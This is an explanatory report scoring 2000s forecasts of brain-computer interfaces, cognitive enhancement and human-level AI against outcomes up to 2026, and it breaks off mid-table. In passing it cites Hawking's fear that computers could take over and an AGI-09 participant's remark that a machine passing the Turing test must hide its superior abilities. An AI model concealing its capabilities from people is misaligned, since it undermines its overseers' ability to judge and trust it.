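# How 2000s forecasts of brain technology and machine intelligence turned out

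## What was being forecast, and how can an old forecast be scored?

During the 2000s, government panels, companies, futurists and early writers on the risks of artificial intelligence put dates on technology that would raise human intelligence and on machines that would match it. The usual candidates for raising intelligence were drugs, implants and direct links between brain and computer. Forecasters disagreed about when these technologies would arrive and whether enhanced humans or intelligent machines would come first. Many of their dates had passed by December 2026, so one can compare the forecasts with what happened, but the result often depends on what one counts as an arrival.

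### Brain–computer interfaces at the start of the period

GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment from the audit office of the US Congress, defines a brain–computer interface (BCI) as an electronic technology that lets a person control an external device with brain signals. "Brain–machine interface" means the same thing. Some definitions also include devices that send signals into the brain. "Neurotechnology" is a broader term for anything that records, stimulates or alters the nervous system.

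Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues (2002), in *Brain–computer interfaces for communication and control*, reviewed the field and found the same sequence of parts in every BCI. Electrodes on the scalp or inside the head pick up electrical activity. Software extracts a feature from the signal, such as the strength of a rhythm or the firing rate of a single cell. A translation algorithm, or decoder, turns the feature into a command, and an output device, which in most systems of the time was a computer screen, carries it out.

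In one system in the review, the user watches a grid of 36 letters and symbols whose rows and columns flash in turn, eight flashes a second, and counts the flashes that light up the wanted letter. About 300 milliseconds after a flash that matters to the user, the voltage over the parietal scalp peaks. The computer averages the responses to each row and column, then selects the letter where the row and column with the largest peaks cross. Wolpaw and colleagues estimated that a user could probably spell one five-letter word a minute.

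A brain-computer interface (BCI) gives the brain a new output in place of nerves and muscles, and using it is a skill that depends on feedback. It doesn't read thoughts in the ordinary sense, and the reviewers objected to the "mind-reading" analogy that most popular accounts used. People who steered a cursor with the mu rhythm, a wave of 8–12 cycles a second over the brain's movement and touch areas, trained in 40-minute sessions two or three times a week. About 80% of them gained significant control within two to three weeks. Most began by imagining movements and relied on this less as they improved.

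Even the best brain-computer interfaces were slow, carrying 10 to 25 bits a minute, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With word-prediction software, 25 bits a minute would produce about two words. One system reached 10 to 12 words a minute, but it worked by detecting where the user was looking, so people who could not control their eyes could not use it.

Implants were rarer still. GAO dates the first implanted BCI in a human to the late 1990s. By the 2002 review, one user had learned to control a cursor through the firing of brain cells that had grown into a hollow glass cone with a recording electrode inside. The user could select about three letters a minute, but still relied on leftover muscle activity to move the cursor in one of its two directions and to make the final selection. Several laboratories could work out the direction of a monkey's or rat's movement from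 the firing of groups of brain cells, though nearly always while the animal was actually moving. Nobody yet knew whether the same patterns would last in an animal or a person who could no longer move.

Almost all of this research aimed at restoration, which means giving back an ability lost to illness or injury. Enhancement means raising a healthy person above their normal level. Enhancing a mental ability is usually called cognitive enhancement, and drugs, genetics or training might do it as well as devices. The same hardware can in principle serve both aims. Wolpaw's later overview, *Brain computer interfaces*, lists replacing, restoring, enhancing, supplementing and improving the body's natural outputs as uses of one basic design.

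BCIs for restoration and for enhancement compete with different alternatives. Schalk (2008), in *Brain–computer symbiosis*, argued for enhancement because computers had become so fast that slow communication between person and machine now limited both. He expected direct links to the brain to speed up that communication in "the coming decades". By his figures, reading, speaking, moving a mouse and similar methods carry between about 1 and 50 bits a second. The best rate in the 2002 review, 25 bits a minute, is roughly 0.4 bits a second. That is much better than nothing for a person who cannot move or speak, but for a healthy person it is worse than the slowest method Schalk listed. A BCI can therefore succeed completely as restoration and be useless as enhancement, so a forecast that doesn't separate the two is hard to judge.

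### Human-level AI and whole brain emulation

Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses "AI" in this older sense, for a machine "capable of human-comparable cognitive performance", and gives "artificial general intelligence" as the less ambiguous modern name. One proposed route is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run the scan as a simulation on a computer. Emulation belongs to both brain technology and machine intelligence, since it would need the instruments of neuroscience to produce a machine mind.

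The AI systems of the early 2000s did narrow tasks. A chess computer had beaten the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. As late as 2008, Schalk wrote that two-year-olds typically outperformed advanced computers at finding their way around and recognising objects, while computers excelled at fast and exact calculation. The proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College had launched the field. Its goals were to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged that researchers had still not fully achieved any of these.

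A forecaster in 2005 had little to extrapolate from in either brain technology or machine intelligence. Brain implants had let one patient write a few letters a minute, and machines were worse than toddlers at everyday perception.

### Rules for a fair score

To be scored, a forecast needs a date and wording that events could contradict. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives a good and a bad example. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. That prediction can be checked as written. Another author predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, but readers have to search his paper to learn what would count as one. When the wording is loose, Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable testable version, without weakening claims the scorer likes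 or inflating those the scorer dislikes. They also require scorers to use the author's original text, because people unconsciously edit their memories and recall having been right.

An old forecast can be scored separately on whether it was accurate and whether it was sensible when it was made. Judging whether it was sensible means ignoring everything that happened afterwards, which hindsight makes difficult. Armstrong and colleagues rate the Dartmouth proposal as wildly inaccurate, but also as the estimate that would have looked most reliable at the time.

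The next thing to settle is what counts as arrival, and there are three candidates:

- a demonstration, in which the technology works at least once, in a laboratory or a trial;
- a medical product, which a regulator has cleared and which patients can get outside a trial (for software, the equivalent is a commercial release);
- a change in society, in which large numbers of ordinary people use the technology and live or work differently because of it.

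More than 25 years passed between the first implanted brain-computer interface (BCI) in a human and the first one that any regulator cleared for sale.

A late forecast is different from a wrong one. A forecast is late if the event happens after the predicted date, and the delay can be measured in years. Machines can now use language fluently, so the Dartmouth group was right that a computer could do it, but its forecast was more than half a century late. If the event still hasn't happened, the forecast has missed its date, and only further evidence can show whether the event is likely to happen. A forecast is wrong in a stronger sense if the event turns out to be impossible or something else has made it pointless.

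The order of two forecast events can be scored separately from their dates, and often more easily. Suppose someone in 2005 expected brain implants to be on general sale in 2015 and conversational machines in 2030. If both came twenty years late, the dates would be badly wrong but the order would be right. The order is settled once the first event happens. The comparison has to use the same kind of arrival for both events. Comparing a laboratory demonstration of a brain implant with the mass use of AI would favor the implant, because laboratory demonstrations come before mass use.

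Forecasts for 2030 or later can only be given an interim verdict, such as "ahead of schedule" or "no sign yet". A forecast for "the 2020s" also has three years left.

### One forecast, several verdicts

*2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), released in August 2005, lists hundreds of dated developments from the British telecoms company BT. One entry, "Thought recognition as everyday input means", is dated 2016–2020, with no definition or explanation. The preface refers to "what we are predicting will happen", but Neild and Pearson then add that they "are just saying they are possible". If the entry claims only that the technology is possible, it is almost impossible to falsify. But a five-year window makes sense only as a claim about when something will happen, so it is fair to score the entry against its dates while noting the hedge.

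If a demonstration counts, the forecast had come true before it was made, because the flashing-grid speller dates from 1988. The entry would then be correct but uninformative for readers in 2005. This also assumes that "thought recognition" means detecting a trained or evoked brain signal. If it means picking up unspoken thoughts, the speller does not qualify.

If a medical product counts, the answer depends on the device and the country. In April 2021, a wireless headset that helps stroke patients regain control of an arm and hand became the first wearable BCI for rehabilitation to receive US marketing authorisation, according to GAO's 2022 briefing *Brain-Computer Interfaces*. That was a few months after the forecast window closed. Implants took longer. China approved one from the Shanghai company Neuracle in March 2026, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first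 brain implant for commercial use*. The device sits on the brain's outer membrane and controls a robotic glove, and the approval covers only people with spinal cord injuries who still have some upper-arm function. The supporting trial had 32 cases, according to Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026).

Neither product quite fits the wording, because "input" suggests operating a computer and both products help people use their hands. The implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink fits better because it lets paralysed people control computers, but it is not on sale. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, November 2026) reported that the US regulator had allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. A little over 30 people had taken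 part in the company's earlier studies.

If the forecast is judged by whether society changed, it failed. Six years after the window closed, people do not use brain signals as they use a keyboard or a voice command. GAO found in 2024 that the risks of brain surgery still limited trials of implants to people with severe disabilities. The entry's own wording supports judging it this way, since "everyday" rules out both a laboratory success and a device for a small group of patients. The fairest verdict is that the forecast missed its date by at least six years. It is still unclear whether the change will come late or not at all. The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device* quotes an expert interviewed by Reuters who thought BCIs could reach practical public use in China within three to five years.

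### Vague wording and famous forecasts

The BT entry is worded so vaguely that scorers could call it a hit, a near miss or a failure, depending on their preferences, without misstating a fact. An admirer will point to the demonstration, while a critic will point to the product's absence from shops. Forecasters who score their own predictions can be biased in the same way, and Armstrong and colleagues found Kurzweil's assessment of his own record very inaccurate. As a partial remedy, they suggest judging a forecast without knowing who made it or, if that isn't possible, imagining that it came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury.

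People also tend to remember forecasts that came spectacularly true or failed absurdly, so the share of hits among famous forecasts mostly reflects what people enjoy repeating. Press coverage adds to this distortion. Wolpaw and colleagues were already complaining in 2002 of "hyperbolic and often misleading media attention" that raised false hopes among the public and made other researchers sceptical.

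The solution is to collect forecasts before looking at how they turned out. Armstrong and Sotala used a database that two researchers had built by searching the literature systematically. It held 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level machines. Even a systematic search finds only published forecasts, and people who publish dates may hold different views from those who don't. Entries from a long list should also be chosen before checking their outcomes, because some of the hundreds will come true by luck. A single entry picked for its interest, like the one on thought recognition, is very weak evidence about the rest.

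## What dates did forecasters of the 2000s give?

In December 2001, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The organisers called the combination "converging technologies", or NBIC. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the NSF edited the conference report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which first appeared in 2002. Its overview listed 20 benefits that could arrive within 10 to 20 years, or between about 2012 and 2022. One was fast, broadband interfaces between the human brain and machines, which would transform factory work, control cars, ensure military superiority and make new sports and art forms possible.

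This is a forecast of a change in society, because the wording requires interfaces in factories, cars and armies.

Some readers at the time found the twenty-year horizon absurd. *Carried Away with Convergence*, in The New Atlantis, compared the report's tone to "a 1950s magazine article foretelling the wonders of the year 2000". Its examples included "brain-to-brain interaction" and the Communicator, a system that would remove barriers to communication.

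### Bainbridge's survey of 2005

Bainbridge later surveyed people from the NBIC programme about the applications it had promised, and published the results as an appendix to Bainbridge and Roco (2005), *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*. The list had 76 applications: the 20 from the 2002 overview, 50 more he gathered from the programme's reports, and six very broad ones. For each, 26 contributors estimated when it would be "substantially achieved" and rated its benefit from 0 to 10. Bainbridge reported the mean rating and the median year, because a median hardly moves when one or two people answer "never". He intended the dates as a convenient record of how far off the contributors thought each goal was, and did not expect them to be accurate.

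They thought most of the goals were close. Of the 76 medians, 55 are 2030 or earlier and only three are after 2050. But their dates were more cautious than those in the 2002 report. Eleven of the report's 20 benefits received a median of 2020 or earlier. The other nine received medians of 2025 or later, beyond the original window, including 2030 for the broadband brain–machine interface. Part of the shift may come from the wording of the question, since "could arrive" is a weaker claim than "substantially achieved".

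Several other entries concern raising human ability:

- by 2025, monitoring of brain activity, together with biofeedback, would help teachers assess how students learn and would improve students' attention;
- by 2030, devices connected directly to the nervous system would "significantly enhance human sensory, motor, and cognitive performance";
- by 2030, "neuroceuticals", meaning non-addictive brain drugs with negligible side effects, would cure mental illness and expand artistic expression;
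- by 2040, a combination of techniques would largely remove the limits on how much information a person can take in;
- by 2045, soldiers would control vehicles and weapons instantly by thinking the commands;
- by 2050, memory enhancement would improve cognition, through such means as external electronic storage and nerve growth factors infused into the brain.

The machine entries begin with communication and information systems that would learn and adapt by themselves by 2020. By 2025, many people would carry a personal database that understood their emotions and worked as an AI adviser, helping them make sense of their feelings and options. A complete map of the connections in the human brain would follow in 2050, and a scientific account of beliefs, desires and intentions as computational processes in 2070. The last of all 76 entries, for 2085, was the computing power and scientific knowledge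 to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain".

These medians don't form a consistent forecast. The interface predicted for 2030 would control cars and ensure military superiority, yet the median date for controlling weapons by thought was 2045. Devices in the nervous system would enhance cognition in 2030, but memory enhancement was not expected until 2050. Each median comes from a separate question, and a different person may have given the middle answer each time, so it may be that no one held all of these views.

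The contributors also did not treat enhancing healthy people as clearly harder than restoring lost abilities. They expected technology to compensate for many disabilities by 2025 and devices to improve a healthy person's senses and thinking by 2030, but did not expect blindness, deafness and immobility to be largely overcome until 2035.

They were not especially keen on the technologies covered in this report either. Control of weapons by thought scored 4.5 out of 10, the lowest on the list, and machines equivalent to the brain scored 5.6. Broadband brain interfaces scored 6.4, enhancing devices 6.8, memory enhancement 6.9, and neuroceuticals and the AI adviser 7.0 each. The highest score, 9.2, went to the technical means of ensuring enough food, clean air and clean water.

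Few of the 26 worked on AI. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on AI forecasts, looked into their backgrounds for its *Bainbridge Survey* and found mostly people from government and national laboratories, universities and companies. Three contributors picked arbitrarily were the head of the NSF's division of behavioural and cognitive sciences, someone from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and someone from HP's laboratories. The 2085 figure therefore shows what well-informed outsiders thought about AI. The group had a different weakness on brain interfaces, because its members had written or spoken for a programme that promoted the technology and so had some reason to be hopeful.

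### BT's timeline

BT's technology timeline, published in the same year, was less formal. Neild and Pearson drew on the previous edition, the web, magazines, newsletters and conversations with experts, and they meant the list to start workshops. They wanted readers to ask whether each entry was likely and whether its date was too early or too late. Their preface called the entries possibilities. The timeline gives overlapping five-year windows for near-term entries and only the decade for later ones.

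In the AI entries, an "AI entity" passes a GCSE, the exam English pupils take at about 16, in 2008–2012 and an A level, the exam for 18-year-olds, in 2011–2015. It gains a degree in 2013–2017 and a master's in 2016–2020. In the 2020s it gains a PhD and wins a Nobel Prize, and in the 2030s it sets up a higher prize of its own. In other entries, chatbots that 95% of the population cannot tell from people appear in 2006–2010. Computers write most of their own software in 2013–2017, when people also start to notice AI as a cause of redundancies. Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge in 2016–2020, and robots become "physically and mentally superior to humans" in the 2030s.

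Brain technology was forecast to start a little later and then keep pace. Sensors that stimulate nerves directly were expected in 2011–2015, and a computer link to the sense organs in 2013–2017. Thought recognition was expected to become an everyday means of input in 2016–2020. The forecasts for the 2020s were a "full direct brain link", electronic brain implants, electronic memory enhancement and "network based telepathy". Those for the 2030s were brain "add-ons" and a transparent interface to smart computers that would make learning unnecessary.

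Because the entries come from so many sources, they sometimes conflict. One has AI raising a chimpanzee or dolphin to human intelligence in the 2020s, but another has a brain implant doing the same for a primate only in the 2040s. An appendix of "wild cards", events that could happen at almost any time, gives 2015 as the earliest date for computers that think like humans and for self-aware machines, while the main list puts robots with "strong AI" in the 2040s. BT's dates for human-level AI therefore range from 2015, at the earliest, to the 2040s. The dates for narrower achievements, such as a machine earning a degree or a chatbot passing for human, are less ambiguous.

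### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil gave his dates in two books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the first, highlighted his forecast that neural implants would spread beyond disabled people in the 2020s, when most people would have them to improve their senses, memory, reasoning and creativity. Kurzweil predicted that by 2020 to 2025 instruments would have the resolution, speed and bandwidth to scan an entire human brain. He also expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power. He forecast that within ten years a telephone would translate an English speaker's words into Japanese in the speaker's own voice.

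In Worth's interview *The Evolution Revolution*, he said that the 1999 book had named 2029 as the year machines would have the full range of human intelligence, and that his 1989 book had given a range around that year. He also recalled that Stanford held a conference about the claim, where the AI experts thought it would take hundreds of years, if it happened at all, and a quarter of them thought it never would. This is his own memory of a debate he took part in, so it is weak evidence of what the experts believed.

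Kurzweil kept 2029 in the 2005 book and set 2045 for the "Singularity", a profound transformation of human capability. According to the publisher's description in the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, his earlier books outlined a merging of human and artificial intelligence. Copying a mind was already part of his public image by January 2000, when MIT Technology Review introduced an interview in *The Story of the 21st Century* by promising that he would explain how to scan a mind into a computer and live forever.

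Kurzweil's implant forecast is bolder than the other two in predicting that most people would have implants, which requires mass surgery or some substitute for it within a decade. BT's entry for electronic brain implants doesn't specify who would have them, and the median answer in Bainbridge's survey concerned what devices would be able to do.

The table puts the most similar forecasts in the same row. Their wording differs between sources, so two entries in a row are not always the same forecast.

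| Development | Bainbridge's 26 contributors (median year) | BT timeline | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain signals as a means of control | 2030, broadband interfaces transform work; 2045, weapons controlled by thought | 2016–2020, thought recognition as everyday input; 2020s, full direct brain link | No separate date |
| Devices that enhance healthy people | 2030 | 2020s, electronic brain implants; 2030s, brain "add-ons" | 2020s, most people have implants |
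| Better memory | 2050 | 2020s | 2020s, through implants |
| Scanning or mapping the whole brain | 2050, all connections mapped | No matching entry | 2020–2025, able to scan the whole brain |
| Machines that converse or advise | 2025, personal AI adviser | 2006–2010, chatbots that 95% of people cannot tell from humans | 2029, Turing test |
| Machines that match or exceed people | 2085, equivalent to the human brain | 2020s, PhD and Nobel Prize; 2030s, robots mentally superior | 2029, full range of human intelligence |

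The forecasters gave dates from the 2020s to the 2030s for brain devices that enhance healthy people. They disagreed far more about when machines would match people, with dates from the 2020s to 2085.

### Surveys of AI timelines, 2005 to 2011

Other polls of the period, which asked only about machines, help show whether 2085 was a typical answer. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects their results and exact questions.

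In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. A poll there included the question "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never". The median answer was therefore after 2056.

That is the most sceptical result of the period, but it is hard to know whose views it reflects. Nobody has a record of how many people voted. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the voters as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on general intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI forecasting, thought that many were probably students and suspected that some took the question to include consciousness. The question's wording resembles the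 1956 proposal, according to which "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it (quoted in Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). "Every aspect" is such a demanding standard that a person could expect machines to do all human work by 2040 and still answer "never".

A year later the futurist and entrepreneur Bruce Klein asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. He received 888 responses, by far the largest sample, and the median answer was somewhere between 2030 and 2050. AI optimists dominated the sample, so it was not representative.

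The most detailed poll comes from AGI-09, a conference in March 2009 for people trying to build artificial general intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 participants. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the rest led or did research in companies and independent organisations. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research. The participants gave dates for four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged about eight), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond the human level.

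According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The 50% dates were 2030 for the third-grade milestone and 2045 for the Nobel milestone. When some participants asked what "Turing test" meant, the organisers told them to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to get through five minutes. The milestone was therefore closer to holding a normal conversation than to doing every kind of mental work.

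Participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, and on little else about the order. One argued that Nobel-level science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes for human must hide its superior abilities. Another thought that progress in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. More money would not help much, in their view. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year for research, they moved their dates by only a few years, and several feared that such a sum would slow the field down. (A typing error meant that some of them read $1 billion.)

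In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, polled the audience at its conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, from about 41% of those present. The definition of a human-level machine was stricter than at AGI-09. It had to be able to substitute for people "in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

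Answers varied widely around those medians. The middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2040 to 2080, the latest was 3050, and two people thought human-level AI was impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised readers to take it "with a large grain of salt".

Some respondents to their poll also tied machine intelligence closely to brain science. Of the 32 who said what the first human-level machine would be like, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as a whole brain emulation. Another 12 expected a design substantially inspired by the brain, and the other 12 expected a wholly artificial one. When asked which milestone would mean that human-level AI was at most five years away, several named emulating an animal's brain, with answers ranging from a mouse to a monkey.

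| Survey | Respondents | What the machine had to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 | Be functionally equivalent to the human brain | 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Unknown | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | Surpass human-level intelligence | 2030–2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Pass a Turing test | 2040 (50% chance) |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 | Substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 (50% chance) |

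The list is nearly complete for these years. AI Impacts also records a poll of 60 people at the AGI-11 conference in 2011, but has no median date for it. Interviews with 37 researchers in 2011 and 2012 gave a 50% chance by 2035.

So 2085 was an outlier among the polls that produced a definite year. Part of the gap comes from the questions. Bainbridge and Klein asked for a date without mentioning probability, so a person might give the year by which the event is more likely than not, or a later year by which they feel confident it will have happened. The choice of respondents probably matters more. People who work on general AI tend to be those who already thought it achievable, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take, as AI Impacts points out. But general AI researchers also know the subject best. In 2011 nobody could tell from the surveys alone whether the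 enthusiasts' optimism or the outsiders' lack of knowledge was the larger source of error.

### Which would come first?

Bainbridge's contributors expected brain interfaces decades before machines equal to the brain, with 55 years between the median dates. They placed the interface first even though it had the harder test to meet. It had to transform work, which means mass use, while the machine forecast required only that the knowledge and computing power to build one existed. They expected even memory enhancement, one of the latest brain technologies on their list, 35 years before the machine.

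However, whether the interface or the machine comes first depends on which machine one picks and who dates it. The personal AI adviser had a median date of 2025, five years before the interface. If the AGI-09 participants' 2040 replaces 2085, the interface's lead shrinks to ten years, and with the early end of Klein's range it disappears. The long lead came mostly from the contributors' pessimism about AI, since they dated interfaces later than BT did.

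BT's timeline puts brain technology and machine intelligence at about the same time. It dates the direct brain link, memory enhancement and the AI with a PhD to the 2020s, and brain add-ons and robots mentally superior to people to the 2030s. Chatbots that pass for human come earlier. Where entries give only a decade, the timeline doesn't show which of two developments in the same decade would come first.

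Kurzweil expected the technologies to merge, with implants bringing machine intelligence into people's heads while separate machines reached the human level. Which came first matters less in his forecast, because the enhanced humans and the intelligent machines would increasingly be the same beings. He predicted that most people would have neural implants in the 2020s and that machines would have the full range of human intelligence by 2029, and these two predictions can still be checked separately.

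## Why did some expect enhanced humans first and others machines first?

Writers who argued about whether enhanced humans or intelligent machines would come first gave their reasons, which a survey's median year does not show. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone can improve a mind without first understanding how it works, and about how quickly researchers in each field can learn from their failures.

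### Vinge's case for building on people

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the best-known case for the human route in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that technology would create minds more intelligent than any human, and that progress would then run beyond human control. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making "within thirty years" claims for thirty years.

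The window is not a date for AI alone. Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from very close links between a person and a computer, or from biological improvement of the brain. Most people pictured only the first. He called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification (IA), and argued that it was very likely "a much easier road" than AI:

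1. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems of developing a mind, and the solutions are in human brains.
2. An AI project has to work out what human minds are and then build machines that are all of that.
3. An IA project can leave the existing mind in place and add to it.
4. So IA will probably reach greater-than-human intelligence with less work.

Vinge also thought it was probably foolish to expect a machine equal to a human before computers were as powerful as a brain. Even then, he expected many false starts in the software, so self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was well beyond that level. At a workshop in 1992, most participants put hardware parity ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that computers might be ten billion times too weak. Interfaces would need better hardware too, but Vinge set no such threshold for them.

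He used the term IA very broadly. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His suggested projects included human–computer teams at chess tournaments, software for group decisions and network access away from a desk. The internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list, and he thought it might bring about the Singularity first.

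Vinge was more careful about brain implants than many who later cited him. He thought a link of 100 bits a second might be feasible, because people could learn to use imprecisely placed electrodes, and that it would greatly help stroke patients. That rate is 240 times the best that Wolpaw and colleagues reported nine years later. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but only if scientists knew the fine structure of the visual system and could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still. This weakens the third step of his argument, since by his own account a fast implant would first require scientists to understand the brain.

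The argument is also hard to test because IA covers so much. If a scientist with a search engine counts, IA had a head start that AI could never make up. A fairer test is whether people with machines can do what the best machines cannot do alone, and whether this stays true as the machines improve. Vinge's chess teams would provide such a test. Lasting victories over unaided computers would support his view, while it would be weakened if the human partners no longer added anything. For implants, the supporting evidence would be a device that greatly improved a healthy person's ability even though its designers had no detailed theory of the brain.

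In July 2010 Vinge told an AI conference that he still expected the Singularity on the same schedule. But his notes for the talk (Vinge 2010, in *The Technological Singularity*) do not repeat the claim that intelligence amplification (IA) is the easier road. They list AI, IA, networks of people and computers, and dense webs of tiny sensors and processors as paths developing at the same time. Biological life, he wrote, "doesn't have legs", because the human side of a network could never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side had much more room to grow. He thought humans with near-term enhancements could still keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. Vinge therefore kept his dates but became less committed to which path would come first, so either an AI or an enhanced human arriving by 2030 would fulfil the 2010 forecast.

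Vinge had hoped in 1993 that intelligence amplification (IA) would be safe, but he concluded that enhancing a few individuals could create a "sinister elite" and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from competing animals. Safety was therefore not his reason for favouring IA.

### Hawking and Kurzweil in 2001

The Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking pointed instead to the time each technology needs for one round of improvement. The German magazine Focus had asked him whether robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered "super race" was the more likely successor to humanity. His answer reached English-speaking readers in a distorted form at the start of September 2001.

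A news story from Berlin, *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), quoted Hawking recommending genetic engineering "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones". In *Hawking*, Carrell (2001) reported in The Independent that the physicist wanted genetically engineered humans, and mentioned wiring computers to the brain as an alternative. The Guardian's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001) focused its headline on DNA but also included his call for a direct connection between brain and computer. It quoted Sue Mayer of the policy group GeneWatch, who thought it naive to expect genetic engineering to keep people ahead of computers.

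Ray Kurzweil's website then asked Hawking for his original words. Angelica (2001) published them on 14 September in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* and blamed the confusion on translation from English into German and back. Kurzweil's site had a stake in the dispute, but the Daily Telegraph printed the same wording a month later in an interview, *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001).

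In the corrected version, Hawking argued that genetic engineering could improve the human race, but that the effect of a change would take about 18 years to see, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. He therefore saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He concluded, "We urgently need to develop direct connections to the brain", so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. The corrected version omits the sentence about following the genetic road, which the newspapers had quoted.

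If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles twelve times in 18 years, so computers would become about 4,000 times more powerful while one generation of modified children grew up. But faster hardware is not the same as greater intelligence, and Hawking's premises don't show how much computing power a machine would need or that a connected brain could use a computer's speed.

Kurzweil (2001) had replied in *Response to Stephen Hawking* on 5 September, before the correction, so he was partly answering something Hawking had not said. He called genetic change through the birth cycle "absurdly slow" because machines would pass the human level before the first modified generation grew up. Gene therapy for adults might avoid the wait once mastered, but people would still have DNA-based brains. By Kurzweil's figures, electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the electrochemical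 circuits between brain cells. Machines could also share knowledge instantly, and he argued that genetic engineering could not overcome the brain's limits in either respect.

Kurzweil agreed with Hawking about direct connections between brains and computers, and proposed making them with nanobots, robots small enough to enter the brain without surgery. The nanobots would communicate wirelessly with brain cells and with each other. They would add trillions of connections to the brain's hundred trillion or so and link it to artificial forms of thought. But he expected even brains enhanced this way to keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of the century.

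The reason is that in a combined mind, the biological part stays roughly the same size while the artificial part grows with the rest of computing. If the two parts start out equal and the artificial part doubles every 18 months, after 15 years it is about 1,000 times larger, and the biological part is about 0.1 per cent of the whole. Kurzweil cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that such a mind would end up almost entirely nonbiological. Whether the human has then kept pace or become a minor part of the mind depends partly on how the terms are defined. Kurzweil was content with the outcome because he saw machine intelligence as derived from human intelligence.

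After the correction, Hawking and Kurzweil agreed that genetics was too slow and that direct links between brains and computers were desirable. Hawking presented the links as a way to stop computers taking over. Kurzweil said they would help only for a limited time, and he did not see "strong AI" as something to avoid.

Their shared argument about genetics would fail if computing stalled for a generation, or if a treatment made adults much more intelligent within a few years. The case for direct brain-computer links requires a link that makes a healthy person better at hard mental work than the same person using an ordinary screen and keyboard. Kurzweil said researchers had already shown that electronics can exchange signals with brain cells, but that isn't enough to make the case. His timetable assumed that scientists would finish reverse-engineering the brain within thirty years. If machines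 reached the human level without that knowledge, one of his reasons for expecting them would be weaker, but the order he predicted could still be right.

### Yudkowsky's case for machines first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought that people who wanted smarter-than-human minds should build them as software. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999, revised 2000 and 2001), he proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. The plan led to the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

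The plan set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. Yudkowsky stated that this was "not the most likely date". It was a deadline. He feared that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would lead to a war that could destroy humanity, and he wanted a superhuman mind to exist before then. His best guesses for when each technology would arrive, if the world continued at its current rate and none of the others came first, were different:

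| Technology | Yudkowsky's best guess |
|---|---|
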